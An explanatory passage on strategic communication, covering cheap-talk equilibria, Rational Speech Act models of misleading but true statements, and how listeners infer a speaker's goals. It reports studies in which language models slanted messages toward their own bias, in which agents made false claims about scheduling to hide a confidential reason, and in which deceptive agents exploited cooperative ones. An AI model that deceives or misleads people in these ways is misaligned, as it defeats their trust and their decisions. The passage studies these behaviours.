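The speaker can still reveal roughly where the state lies. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for states below 0.26 and one for states above it. The listener responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A speaker at exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so she doesn't care which message she sends. She prefers the first message at any lower state and the second at any higher state, so she has no reason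 to lie.

In general, each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, which means that *N* intervals fit only if

$$2bN(N-1)<1$$

With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible, so the speaker conveys no information. Basic RSA has no equivalent of this result, because its truthful speaker never prefers to be vague when messages take no effort to send.

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether simple reinforcement learners would discover these equilibria. Their version had six states, six messages and eleven actions, and they ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Most pairs reached an equilibrium almost exactly, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. In this version, the speaker can't convey anything in equilibrium once the bias is above 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled on either the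 most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. At lower biases they often revealed less than they could have, and they communicated perfectly only when the bias was almost zero.

Language models behaved very differently. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the speaker's role in a single round. They sorted the states into 20 equal bins and measured how much of the information about the state each message carried. The pooled figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.

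| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Share of information in that equilibrium | Share in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually reported the state ω plus their own bias *b*. These messages count as highly informative because a listener who knew this could subtract the bias and recover the exact state. But a listener who took the number literally would choose ω + *b*, exactly what the speaker wanted, so even highly informative messages can mislead a trusting listener.

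Telling the models to be honest or to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore play the equilibrium when given the number of intervals, but they didn't do so on their own.

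### True statements that mislead

A speaker can also mislead a listener without saying anything false. Suppose a component is equally likely to be good or fair. Both kinds pass a basic test, but only good ones pass a strict one. The seller's agent can truthfully report either that a component passed the basic test or its result on the strict test.

At α = 1, a cooperative speaker mentions only the basic test one time in three, whichever kind of component she has. A listener who assumes cooperation therefore learns nothing from "it passed the basic test" and keeps its belief that the component is good at 0.50. But a seller who wants the component to seem good won't admit that it failed the strict test. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, extend RSA to such speakers by adding a second term to the utility:

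$$U(u\mid s)=\log L_0(s\mid u)+\beta\log L_0(s^{*}\mid u)$$

Here *s* is the true state, *s*\* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe in, and β is how strongly she wants this. At β = 1, a seller with a fair component always says that it passed the basic test, whereas a seller with a good one says this only one time in five. A listener who knows the seller's goal and hears this lowers its probability that the component is good from 0.50 to 0.17. Passing the basic test is weak evidence that the component is good, but the listener counts the statement against the seller because she would probably have given stronger evidence if she had it.

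Barnett and colleagues tested this with 723 people. In their game, participants judged whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches, was above 5 inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks showed them one, and participants knew which verdict the contestant wanted. About two-thirds of participants had said beforehand that they expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence first. When these people saw a stick only 1 inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average judgement moved against the contestant, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Those who hadn't expected the strongest evidence first averaged 50.1. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so some other difference between them could have contributed.

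Silence can mislead a trusting listener even more than weak evidence does. Suppose 30 per cent of a seller's components have a known fault, and any report about a component has an utterance cost of 0.5 nats. A cooperative seller at α = 7 would almost always report a fault and would usually say nothing about a sound component. A listener who assumes cooperation therefore becomes 99.6 per cent sure after silence that the component is sound. If the seller never mentions faults, the correct probability is still 70 per cent.

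A listener who knows the seller's goal can sometimes infer quality from the seller's silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of speakers who can withhold information but can't lie to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. If sellers can prove their components' quality for free, the one with the best component will do so. Silence then suggests a worse component, so the seller with the next best one also gains by speaking, and the same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, down to the worst. This works only if the listener knows that the seller has evidence it could have shown.

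Language models mislead each other in this way even when not instructed to. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned work for four employees in a simulated company. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment. One of the two had to work with him, and other agents kept asking for reasons. Of the 135 open-model agents that tried to avoid the pairing, 107 made false claims about scheduling or suitability, or passed off a true consideration as their real reason. A listener that assumed the speaker was cooperative would believe the reason and might try to solve the wrong problem, perhaps by changing a meeting time.

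An agent could remain honest and maintain confidentiality by refusing to explain or by no longer pursuing its employee's preference. Stronger instructions about confidentiality reduced the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71 to 1 per cent, but most runs still ended without a valid assignment.

### Working out what the speaker wants

A listener often doesn't know whether a speaker is cooperative. Barnett and colleagues note that it can treat the strength of the speaker's agenda as another unknown and infer it together with the state:

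$$L_1(s,\beta\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid s,\beta)\,P(s)\,P(\beta)$$

Suppose the listener thinks the seller is equally likely to be cooperative (β = 0) or to want the component to seem good (β = 1). After hearing only that the component passed the basic test, the listener raises the probability that the seller wants it to seem good from 0.50 to 0.64, and lowers the probability that it is good to 0.29. A trusting listener would put the probability that the component is good at 0.50, and a listener certain that the seller wants it to seem good would put it at 0.17.

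The information in a message can depend almost entirely on the speaker's goal. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), agents based on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, played a repeated game in which each could cooperate with its partner or exploit it. Messages from agents instructed to be benevolent carried 0.50 bits of information about the sender's next action, compared with 0.02 bits for agents instructed to deceive.

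In a second game, four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain. With one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, allowing messages raised the deceptive agent's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered the benevolent agents' earnings from 2.14 to 1.38. Letting agents send messages can therefore harm the cooperative ones if they can't tell whom to believe.

Inferring a speaker's goals is also difficult because a speaker with an agenda may try to look cooperative. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) discusses a flight attendant who, when asked in court whether she had falsified an incident report, replied that a colleague had once corrected one. A listener who assumed she was being cooperative would take this as a denial, although she never denied it. The paper compared language models' judgements of courtroom exchanges with people's.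 Larger models generally agreed with people more closely, but models trained to reason often did worse, especially at recognizing when an answer had harmed the speaker's case.

### Learning about the partner and hedging

Repeated interaction gives an agent evidence about its partner. White, Pandey and Pan's method, RSA+C3, gives the speaker several models of the literal listener, each based on a different group of people. After each of the partner's guesses, the method selects the model that gives that guess the highest probability. If a British speaker says "boot" to mean a car's trunk and her partner chooses a shoe, the American model fits better, so she can choose a different word next time.

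They tested the method in Codenames Duet, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other picks matching words from a board of 25. The method significantly increased how often simulated players from different groups won together. All the players came from the same dataset of human games, so this was an easier test than one with a partner unlike any in the data.

Choosing a single model can be risky when there is little evidence, so an agent can instead keep several and weight each by its probability. In the game with the blue square, a listener might think it equally likely that the speaker is plain, picking any true word at random, or careful, choosing words with α = 4. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.64. Its average remaining surprise is 0.49 nats with the plain speaker and 0.19 with the careful one. Compared with the fully pragmatic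 listener, it avoids about nine-tenths of the damage from reading too much into a plain speaker and keeps about half the benefit of understanding a careful one.

The same method limits the harm from mismatched priors. If the backup operator allows a 10 per cent chance that the monitor considers failure the obvious outcome, silence raises the odds of success to about 171 to 1 instead of 700 million to 1.

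Hedging between the literal and pedagogic models worked less well with real people. Milli and Dragan's mixture of the two predicted people's actions much better than either model alone, but their robot was no better at working out what people wanted. They proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring its cause. In their counterexample with nine observations, the model that predicts the actions better gives the correct causes a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. Kang and colleagues' close but imperfect copies of a partner showed a similar gap between resembling the partner and interpreting it correctly.

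Hedging also protects an agent only against the kinds of partner it has listed as possible. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner could start by trusting only the literal content of its messages, and ask for clarification when a wrong guess would be worse than asking. If the partner might have different goals, the agent needs to check even the literal content against other evidence.
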